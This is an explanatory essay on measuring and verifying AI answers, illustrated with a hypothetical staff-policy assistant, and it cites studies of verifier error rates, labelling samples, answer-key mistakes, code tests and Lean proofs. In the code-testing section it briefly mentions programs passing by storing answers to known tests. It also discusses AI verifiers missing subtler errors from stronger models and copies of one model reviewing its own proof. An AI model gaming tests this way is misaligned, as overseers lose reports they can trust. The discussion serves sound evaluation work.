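Zhou and colleagues used another model to check a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts for errors in GPT-4o's own solutions. The share of false rejections that contained such an error rose with problem difficulty, reaching 39.1% on hard problems. Faulty solving is therefore a major cause of false rejections, though it doesn't explain most of them.

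A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can score below chance on multiple-choice questions. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer, because none match its own. It rejects a wrong answer only when the producer has picked the other wrong option, which happens about half the time. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on hard logical problems, some of which have three options. When answers are open-ended, two wrong answers seldom match, so a verifier that can't solve the problem still rejects most wrong solutions, simply because they differ from its own wrong answer. This may be why difficulty had so little effect on the true negative rate.

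If checking consists partly of solving, practice at one should help with the other, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found. The researchers trained some copies of three models only to produce solutions and others only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. On six benchmarks, the copies trained to judge solved problems about as well as the copies trained to solve, and used much shorter reasoning. One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small, so the result needs repeating on large models.

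### Stronger producers make subtler errors

The true negative rate depended far more on which model had written the solution. Stronger producers tend to fail on harder problems, so Zhou and colleagues compared producers using only problems on which all 15 had made at least one error. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak producer, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a strong one.

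Wrong solutions from weak producers tend to contain errors that are easy to detect. When asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but a few lines later it counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A verifier can reject this solution without knowing that the answer is 13/18. Strong producers are more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason correctly from there. Across nearly 100,000 wrong solutions, contradictions, arithmetic errors and missing final answers became less common as the producer got stronger.

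The fall from 68% to 17% may have another explanation, since the verifier and the stronger producer both belong to the Qwen series and the weaker producer does not. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resemble their own. Resemblance may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' verifiers showed the same trend. *Hard2Verify* provides a clearer test, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked all three models' solutions to olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest producer, and all three verifiers, including Claude Sonnet 4, caught its errors most easily.

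Zhou and colleagues also repeated their tests with newer verifiers. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict still caught fewer errors from stronger producers, although errors on easy problems did become easier for them to catch. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, showed the same pattern as the older verifiers.

This matters when the policy assistant is upgraded. Suppose the current assistant makes 1,000 errors a month and the verifier catches 80% of them, so 200 reach the staff. A better assistant might make only 500 errors, but if they are subtle enough that the verifier catches only half, 250 will reach the staff. The assistant would make fewer errors overall, but an answer the verifier accepted would be slightly more likely to be wrong.

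The effect also works in favour of weak producers, because a verifier can remove so many of their errors. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o had discarded the solutions it judged wrong, the difference was 2.5 points. Checking was cheaper than producing as well. When GPT-4o solved these problems itself, it got 95.2% right and wrote 482 tokens per problem. When it only checked the work of Qwen3-4B, the solutions it accepted were 95.4% right, and it wrote 193. (The small model was right 93.8% of the time without any help, so there wasn't much left to improve.)

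### A model's own answers

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The invented verifier that checks all of the policy assistant's answers has a gain of 97.6% − 90% = 7.6 percentage points. They found that the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a model in a different family. When strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 checked their own answers, the gain was close to zero.

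One explanation is that these models already check their work while writing a solution. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The older models gained more from a separate check, which could explain why Song and colleagues saw self-improvement in still older ones. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking, but the difference is large.

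Checking answers with another company's model helps less than one might hope, because different models make some of the same mistakes. *The Future of Facts* reports that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected the same correct share prices more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

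### When a better verifier helps

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models that solved more problems were better verifiers on average, but the relationship depended on problem difficulty. For problems of medium difficulty, it was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

On hard problems, models that were better at solving were little better at verifying answers. Within one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their verification scores were about 10 points apart. Evidently, a model that knows the right answer won't always notice errors in someone else's solution.

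*Hard2Verify* shows that verifiers accept almost everything when the work is far beyond them. The weaker the verifier, the closer its true positive rate was to 100% and its true negative rate to zero. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 87% on individual steps of the solutions, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%, although it had done respectably on an older test of the same kind.

Longer reasoning can help a model work through a proof. In *Hard2Verify*, it raised the open model gpt-oss-120B's score from 61 to 75, on a scale that combines the true positive and true negative rates and penalises a low value of either. Asking a smaller model for up to 16 quick verdicts and taking the majority gave no meaningful improvement. Longer reasoning can't supply a basketball score that the model never learned, however, and in the tests on share prices, basketball and the lottery it left production scores flat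 and barely changed balanced accuracy. It made GPT 5.4 accept more right answers (90% instead of 82%) but reject slightly fewer wrong ones (61% instead of 64%).

### Why the studies disagree

Two studies seem to contradict each other. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. *Hard2Verify* reports that on very hard mathematics, all three models that checked their own work had higher verification rates than solve rates.

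The *Hard2Verify* comparison is easy to pass. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to problems from recent olympiads, and they judged 58% of the steps correct. The solve rate is the share of a solution's steps that are right, and the verification rate is the share on which the model agrees with the experts. A model that accepted every step without reading it would have a verification rate exactly equal to its solve rate. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones:

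verification rate − solve rate = (share of steps that are wrong × true negative rate) − (share that are right × false rejection rate)

The marking scheme may also help the verifiers. The experts marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a model that finds the first mistake can get credit for rejecting the later steps that depend on it.

The same formula shows how the share of wrong answers can reverse a result. The invented verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 85% whatever share of the answers is wrong. The table compares it with assistants of different quality.

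| Assistant's accuracy | Verdicts that are correct | Verdicts minus assistant's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | +35 points | 81.8% | +31.8 points |
| 70% | 87% | +17 points | 91.3% | +21.3 points |
| 90% | 89% | −1 point | 97.6% | +7.6 points |

Checking looks much easier than producing in the top row and slightly harder in the bottom row, although the verifier is the same. The two scores are equal when the assistant is right about 89% of the time. Checking will therefore tend to look harder than producing in studies whose models solve most of the tasks, and easier in studies that use olympiad problems. Verifier gain is positive even in the bottom row, but it also shrinks as the assistant improves, so it is no better for comparing verifiers that checked different assistants' answers.

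Another difference lies in the wrong answers that researchers choose. It is easier to reject "banana" as the capital of France than "London", as *The Future of Facts* points out. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models often miss a small error in a solution that is otherwise correct, and that they are better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. A test with many such near misses will produce low verification scores. (Giving the models explicit criteria improved them.)

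Errors that researchers make on purpose can also be easier to catch than errors that models make on their own. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested three models on spotting false citations. They caught 92–100% of the citations designed to deceive them, but only 66–73% of the false citations that GPT-5.1 had written. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models, but the other two also caught its citations least often. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that tests of a verifier must use errors from the producer it will check.

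A verifier's form also affects whether it errs towards accepting or rejecting. Models that read a solution and give a verdict usually err towards accepting. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a specialised model that was an exception, accepting only 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones, in a test where the wrong answers were artificial. In *VerifierBench*, where models write programs to do the checking, all 19 models erred towards rejecting, including the best, GPT-6 Astra. On average, their programs accepted 79.2% of valid work when the task was to call software tools correctly, but only 40.2% when it was to write code. A likely reason is that a program is written to test for particular solutions, and there are many valid ways to write code.

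The policy assistant differs from nearly all of these test cases because it answers from documents, is right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes itself. The company can use published rates to choose which verifiers to try, but it can find out how well one works only by running it on answers the assistant has given, including a fair number that people have already found to be wrong.

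## Labelling a sample and analysing the errors

The policy assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, too many for anyone to read, but two people who know the policies can each read 200 of them in about 17 hours. The company can use their labels to estimate the assistant's accuracy. The labels also identify errors, which the company needs to fix the assistant and test verifiers.

### A definition of right

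The markers first need a written definition of a correct answer. For factual questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it answers what was asked and makes no material factual error. Markers in that study could also record that an answer was an abstention, or that they couldn't determine whether it was correct.

For staff policies, the definition of a wrong answer also has to cover omissions. An answer might give the normal parental leave but leave out an exception for staff in their first year. It contains no false statement, but a new employee who relies on it could plan months of leave that the company won't pay for. The company might count an answer as wrong if it omits anything that would change what the employee should do.

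Markers have to read the question as closely as the policy. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, describe a case from ConditionalQA, a public test, in which an employee has a grievance meeting. The question is who can go with her apart from a colleague or her union representative, but the stored answer includes both. The full list is the right answer to a second question about the same policy, which is simply who can go with her.

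### Two hundred answers out of ten thousand

The company should draw the 200 answers at random from all those the assistant gave that month, so that each answer has the same chance of being selected. Complaints are a poor substitute because they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

Suppose that 180 of the 200 answers are right, so the estimated accuracy is 90%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives the margin on either side:

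margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.042

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number marked. The assistant's accuracy for the month is probably between 86% and 94%, which means about 580 to 1,420 wrong answers. If the company drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. The margin hardly depends on the total of 10,000 answers, but it is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving the margin would take 800 marked answers.

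The formula fails when the markers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose they read 300 answers about leave and all are right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate of up to about 1% is therefore still plausible. In general, the upper 95% limit on the error rate after n trials without an error is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

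A company can label a larger share of the answers it suspects, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Feng and colleagues had 998 answers to trivia questions and a new grading program that graded 167 of them differently from older programs. People labelled all 167, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. In the calculations, each of the 233 counted as 831 ÷ 233, or about 3.6 answers.

### Measuring agreement

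The two markers should work separately, because someone who has seen a colleague's verdict may simply go along with it. Suppose their marks on the 200 answers come out like this:

| | Marker B: right | Marker B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker A: right** | 174 | 6 |
| **Marker A: wrong** | 6 | 14 |

They agree on 188 answers, or 94%, which sounds better than it is. Two people who called 90% of the answers right at random, without reading them, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when markers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

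kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues' two markers agreed on only 89% of 400 answers, disagreeing on 44, yet their kappa was 0.74. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, which made agreement by chance less likely. The whole table of marks is therefore worth keeping along with the kappa.

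A third person then settles the 12 disagreements. In this example, six of them turn out to be wrong answers, which, added to the 14 that both markers rejected, makes 20 wrong answers in total. Reading the disagreements can also reveal gaps in the definition.

People tend to agree less about why an answer failed, or how much harm it could do, than about whether it was right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers marked wrong on public tests and say whether the fault lay with the model, the grading or the test itself. Two people reviewed 196 of the answers. They chose the same cause for 140 (71%) and agreed on whether the model was at fault for 174 (89%). *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for the accuracy of answers and 0.37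 for the severity of harm.

Markers can also give the same verdict for different reasons. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found this among people whose scores for chatbot answers were unanimous. Each marker should therefore write down a reason for every "wrong" verdict.

### Notes first, categories later

The error analysis starts with those reasons. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend that an expert in the field read the outputs, write free-form notes on them and focus on the first thing that went wrong, since one early mistake can cause several later ones. For example, if the policy assistant opens last year's travel policy, quotes its taxi limit accurately and then tells an employee that her claim is too high, only the choice of document needs fixing.

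The expert then groups similar notes into error types and counts how often each occurs. After about 30 cases, an AI agent can help by searching for more examples of the same errors. The expert stops when further reading no longer adds or changes a type. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied cases. A pool chosen for variety helps the expert find error types but can't show how common they are, so the counts should come from the random sample.

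Finding the first mistake is harder when an AI agent has worked through a long task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person and Claude Opus 5.5 examined 30 failed runs and agreed exactly on where the agent had gone wrong in only 15.

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a marking scheme before looking at any data. Starting from a ready-made list of error types would be quicker, but the list can miss errors. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice in Indonesian, three experts wrote 53 free-form notes without seeing any list, and the researchers sorted these into nine types. Two of the nine had no counterpart in the list that a model used to classify errors: breaking the profession's rules for stating a nutritional diagnosis, and adding unsupported material, which the model's "hallucination" label had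 missed.

When a model invents the error types, its analyses of the same failure can be inconsistent. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes 12 automated analyses of a run in which an agent had relied on an out-of-date company filing. Seven recommended changing the prompt, while others recommended changing the agent's architecture or the description of one of its tools.

### Criteria that shift

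Reading outputs also changes people's idea of a right answer. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine programmers grade a language model's attempts to list the entities mentioned in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria only while grading.

Some participants wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants began by failing any list that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

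Adding a criterion helps markers catch errors they would otherwise miss. Relaxing one is riskier, because the standard may drop to the level the model can reach.

The study observed nine people in short sessions, so it can't show how long the drift lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, since the criteria depend on the outputs and a new model produces new outputs. *RubricCraft* (2026) builds on the study and cites it as its closest precedent. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also derives criteria from outputs, and adds that anyone who gives graded scores has to compare outputs across the scale to find which criteria separate one score from the next.

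The company can limit the problem by revising its definition on a practice batch, then keeping it unchanged while measuring accuracy on a fresh sample. If the definition has to change partway through the 200 answers, the markers should re-mark the earlier ones.

### Common errors and harmful errors

Suppose that the 20 wrong answers fall into four types, and that the company makes a rough guess at what each error costs.

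| Type | Example | Errors in sample | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | Gives last year's taxi limit | 9 | £10 | £90 |
| Omitted exception | Gives the normal parental leave to someone in their first year | 5 | £200 | £1,000 |
| Misread question | Explains sick pay to someone who asked about sick notes | 4 | £5 | £20 |
| Invented rule | Promises to pay for home internet, which no policy mentions | 2 | £100 | £200 |

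Outdated rules are the most common type of error, and the company could prevent most of them by removing old pages from the assistant's search. That would raise accuracy from 90% to as much as 94.5%, but it would cut the total cost by only 7%. It would not prevent omitted exceptions, where the assistant found the right page but overlooked a paragraph. To prevent those, the company could give the model the whole section instead of a short extract and require it to list any exceptions. If this worked every time, accuracy would rise only to 92.5%, but the total cost would fall by 76%.

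A repair may reduce one type of error but not others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, compared five models' answers to the same physics problems with and without software tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors stayed about the same. The most useful repair also differs between models. On another set of problems, 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 errors were incomplete or unsupported arguments, while 29 of GLM-5.2's 47 were calculation errors.

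Where money is a poor measure of harm, a company can use a severity scale. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a World Health Organization scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The number of errors can be a poor guide to their severity. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro's only error was critical, while OpenAI's o3, an older model, made no critical mistakes but produced nine hallucinations and five cases of looping or self-completed text.

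Omissions deserve particular attention. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that most of the severe errors in AI medical advice were failures to recommend something necessary. Omissions are also easy to overlook, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that automated markers are far worse at spotting them than at spotting false statements.

The counts in the table are too small to be precise. Nine errors in a sample of 200 could correspond to about 210 to 840 a month, and five could correspond to 80 to 570, so the company can't be sure that outdated rules are the most common type. The ranking by harm is less sensitive to the company's guesses about cost. Even if an omitted exception cost only £20, the five in the sample would cost more than the nine outdated rules.

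### Related questions and small groups

The margin of four points assumes that the company drew each answer separately. If it instead drew 40 conversations and marked all five answers in each, it would learn less, because answers in one conversation often depend on the same page and tend to be right or wrong together. The standard correction divides the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 200 answers are then worth only about 67 separate ones, and the margin grows to seven points.

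*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and reports a clear case of errors that occurred together. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it, largely because in the test with search it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. *CLASHarness* (2026) measured the same tendency in agents that operate computers. GPT-6 Astra passed every check in 28.7% of tasks, but would have done so in only 13.8% if failures on individual checks had been independent.

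When the correlation is unknown, researchers often use a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws whole conversations at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many as the sample contains. It calculates the accuracy and repeats the process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In one test, Feng and colleagues resampled whole questions this way because two models had answered each one.

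An average can also hide a group with a much higher error rate. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, but the figure for Gemini was 76%, more than double that of any other assistant.

Accuracy figures for small groups can also mislead. Suppose that 20 of the policy assistant's 200 answers concern pensions and 15 of these are right. The accuracy is 75%, with an interval from about 53% to 89%. Even if the assistant were 90% accurate on every topic, a company that checked 20 answers on each of ten topics would have more than a one in three chance of finding five or more errors in at least one topic. The company should therefore mark a new batch of pension answers before concluding that the assistant is worse on pensions. Zhang and colleagues decline to compare models on branches of physics with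 only three problems, because a single problem changes a score by 33 points.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The people who write the reference answers also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems that it had in fact solved. When they consulted the experts who had set these problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted answers that followed any of the conventions the agents had chosen.

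Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 30 of a test's 1,000 stored answers are wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time makes 300 real errors and has about 21 right answers marked wrong, so only 7% of its apparent errors are false. At 99% accuracy, it would make 10 real errors and have about 30 right answers marked wrong, so three-quarters of its apparent errors would be false. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar problem on a benchmark of difficult images, where 42–48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

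Ansari and colleagues' review gives detailed counts for GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong recent model from OpenAI, which has since released its successor, GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions from four physics tests, and its answers to 250 were marked wrong.

| Test | Answers marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
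| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **250** | **143** | **95** | **12** |

Fewer than 5% of the apparent errors were the model's own. In one question, the answer key gave −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative, because of an arithmetic mistake in the last line. One of the grading errors was to reject P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

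Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions that the model still mostly failed after they had corrected the tests. Some of its mistakes resemble the policy assistant's. It sometimes answered a related question instead of the one asked. In one case, it found three numbers correctly but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. It also overlooked special cases that a question explicitly allowed.

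The share of false errors varies too much between tests for a figure from one to be applied to another. *KLEAR* (2026) classified 5,808 wrong answers on Korean-language benchmarks and attributed only 342 (6%) to defective questions. Most of the others were errors in knowledge (3,422) or in applying it (1,736).

An answer key can be wrong even when written rules determine the answers. Xiao and Cai examined a test on tax rules whose answer key came from a program. The program had left out an instruction to enter zero in place of a negative number, and correcting this changed 27 of 300 answers. In one case, the key gave a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703.

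If many systems have taken a test, their results can help locate errors in its answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags questions that stronger models seem to get wrong more often than weaker models do. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an audit of Arabic tests, points out that rechecking only the answers marked wrong misses faulty labels on questions that every model appears to get right. Rechecking this way also biases the result, since it can only raise a score. The bias is probably small in *TheoPhysEval*, where the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a wrong answer would seldom match a wrong key. It could be much larger for policy questions, many of which have a yes-or-no answer.

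Feng and colleagues estimate that, in a public collection of trivia answers, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were right and about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. If the policy markers made mistakes at the same rates, 6 of their 20 rejected answers would be right and about 7 of their 180 accepted ones would be wrong. Rechecking only the rejected answers would raise the measured accuracy from 90% to 93%, although the true figure for the sample would be slightly below 90%. Rechecking the 180 accepted answers as well would take one person about 15 hours.

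## Checks that use the rules and records of a field

Marking answers by hand shows how often the policy assistant is wrong, but the markers read only 200 of the month's 10,000 answers. To check the rest, the company needs a cheaper method. Some fields already have one. Programmers run a program to see whether it works, and lawyers look up the cases that a brief cites. These checks compare an output with something outside the model, so how well a wrong answer is written doesn't affect whether it passes.

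### Running the code

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Suppose the company pays 45p a mile for the first 100 miles of a trip and 25p a mile after that, and the assistant writes a short program to calculate claims. A tester works out by hand that the claim for a 40-mile trip should be £18, and the program returns £18.

A program that passes its tests may still be wrong. One that pays 45p for every mile passes any test of up to 100 miles, but it pays £67.50 for a 150-mile trip instead of £57.50. If one trip in 20 is longer than 100 miles, there is a 36% chance that 20 tests drawn at random from past claims will include no long trip. A tester who has read the rule could catch the error with a single test at 150 miles.

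The expected results of a test should come from the rule itself. If one model writes both the program and the tests, the same misreading of the rule can appear in both, and every test will pass. A program can also pass by storing the answers to known tests, so evaluators often keep some tests private.

Running the code is a good way to find functions and packages that don't exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 three-turn coding conversations. A response counted as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that did not exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the data library pandas. The models included GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which newer models have since replaced. Without web search, GPT-5.2 made such an error in 32.2% of responses and Opus in 25.7%. With search, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 15.8% but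 Opus's rose to 29.0%.

A missing package usually stops a program at once. A missing function can stay hidden longer, because languages such as Python look up a function only when they run the line that calls it. Tests that never run that line won't expose the error.

Code that passes its tests may also be insecure or hard to maintain. The benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 therefore applies a stricter standard. It has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page where the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also describes other benchmarks.

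Running a test takes seconds, so most of the effort goes into writing it. Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. For example, the *VerifierBench* programs rejected most of the valid code.

### Proof checkers and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the axioms. A proof that omits a case fails the check, however convincing it looks. An author can temporarily fill a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean gives a warning.

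Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms its author supplied. It doesn't check whether an added axiom is true, or whether the formal statement means what the author intended. The *p_ne_np* entry in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, with two axioms and no sorries (placeholders for missing proofs). *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) offers a proof of the opposite. They can't both be right, and neither has settled the question, but Lean could accept both without malfunctioning.

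Another package, Reservoir's *P vs NP*, formally refutes several of its own earlier assumptions. One was so broad that it also applied to formulas with the answers built in. A false assumption like this is dangerous because anyone who adds it as an axiom can prove any statement, including 1 = 2.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what people still have to check. The hypothesis concerns satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three of n true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that this is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted refutations in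 October 2026, each with a Lean proof.

It is easy to write a formal statement that looks like a refutation but isn't one. Compare these two:

- There is a program that solves the problems quickly for every n.
- For every n, there is a program that solves the problems quickly.

The first would refute the hypothesis, if "quickly" means in fewer steps than the hypothesis allows. The second is trivially true, because there are only finitely many problems for any particular n, so a program could store all the answers. In Lean, the two statements might differ only in the order of a few symbols, and the kernel would accept a correct proof of either.

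Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Anthropic's paper, which the article quotes, states that AI models wrote its Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Human readers add most at this comparison step, since copies of one model may misread a statement in the same way. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's manuscript and Lean files are both public, so anyone can compare them. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler refutation that came a month later and gives mathematicians a second reason to accept the result.

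Reading the formal statements takes far less time than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists twelve main results and the axioms each one uses, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But when an OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem in May 2026, independent mathematicians checked the proof themselves and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

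Translating a proof into Lean is also getting faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Lean is of little use for checking the policy assistant's answers, though, because nobody has written the company's policies as formal statements.

### Units, totals and limits

Simple arithmetic can catch many errors in quantities. Suppose the assistant tells an employee that an 80-mile trip at 45p a mile pays £3,600. The error is in the units, because 80 × 45 gives 3,600 pence, or £36. If the assistant lists £280 for a hotel, £70 for meals and £36 for a taxi, the total should be £386, so an answer of £368 contains a mistake. If it allows two hours for a 200-mile drive, the employee would have to average an unrealistic 100 miles an hour.

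The same methods work on published statistics. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report on US elections, covers six models, ten states, two languages and 20 questions per state. These multiply to 2,400 answers, the total the report states. Each model answered 150 ordinary voter questions in English, so its accuracy must be a whole number divided by 150. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 89.3% is possible because it matches 134 correct answers, but no whole number of correct answers would give 89.5%.

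Other figures in the report don't quite match. It gives DeepSeek's accuracy as 63% in one place and 64% in another, a difference of about one answer. Checking the arithmetic isn't enough to tell which is right. The report also lists 29% of English answers as faulty, but the percentages for the three kinds of fault (16%, 6% and 6%) add up to 28%. That gap is probably due to rounding, so an automatic check of totals needs to allow small differences.

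A wrong formula can still give the right units. Kinetic energy is ½mv², and someone who forgets the ½ gets an answer in joules that is twice the correct value. A check of totals misses two errors that cancel out, or two correct amounts entered on each other's lines. None of these checks would detect that the assistant had used last year's mileage rate, because the amounts would still add up. However, the checks take very little effort to run once a program can pick out the numbers and their units.

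### One answer, four claims

A prose answer is easier to check one statement at a time. Suppose an employee going to a conference in Berlin asks which expenses she can claim, and the assistant's answer makes four statements, each with a source.

| Claim | Source cited | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis from the airport, up to £40 | Travel policy, section 4 | Yes | Yes |
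| Hotels, up to £180 a night | Travel policy, section 5 | Yes | No: £180 is the limit for London, and it is £140 elsewhere |
| Meals, up to £35 a day | Expenses policy, section 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claims are due within 30 days | Expenses policy, section 9 | Yes | Yes |

All four sources exist, so someone who checked only that would accept the whole answer. Even a glance at section 5 might not reveal the mistake, because the figure of £180 appears there. To catch it, a reader has to notice that the figure applies to London. The employee could lose £40 a night by relying on the answer.

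Three of the four claims are right, but the answer is wrong. Counting correct claims can therefore give a much higher score than counting correct answers. If every answer contained four claims and errors were independent, an assistant that got 90% of its claims right would get only 66% of its answers right, and one that got 90% of its answers right would get 97.4% of its claims right.

Whoever splits the answer needs to keep each condition with the claim it applies to. For example, "hotels up to £180 if your manager agrees" might be true even though "hotels up to £180" is false.

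Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions, since there is no claim to look up. If staff must book hotels through a travel desk to be reimbursed, an answer that omits this could still pass on all four claims. De la Fuente and colleagues dealt with this by listing everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines and exceptions, before they marked the answers. The company could write similar lists for its most common questions.

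A program can do part of the checking if the assistant has to quote the rule behind each claim. The program would search for each quotation in the current policies. Of the 20 errors in the labelled sample, this could catch at most the nine outdated rules and the two invented ones. It would miss the five omitted exceptions and the four misread questions, because the quotations in those answers might be accurate.

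If the whole month followed the same pattern, the search would reject 550 of the 1,000 wrong answers. If it rejected no right answers, 9,000 of the remaining 9,450 (95.2%) would be right. The true percentage would probably be lower, because an assistant that has to quote something may attach a real but irrelevant sentence to an invented rule.

### Invented cases and unsupported claims

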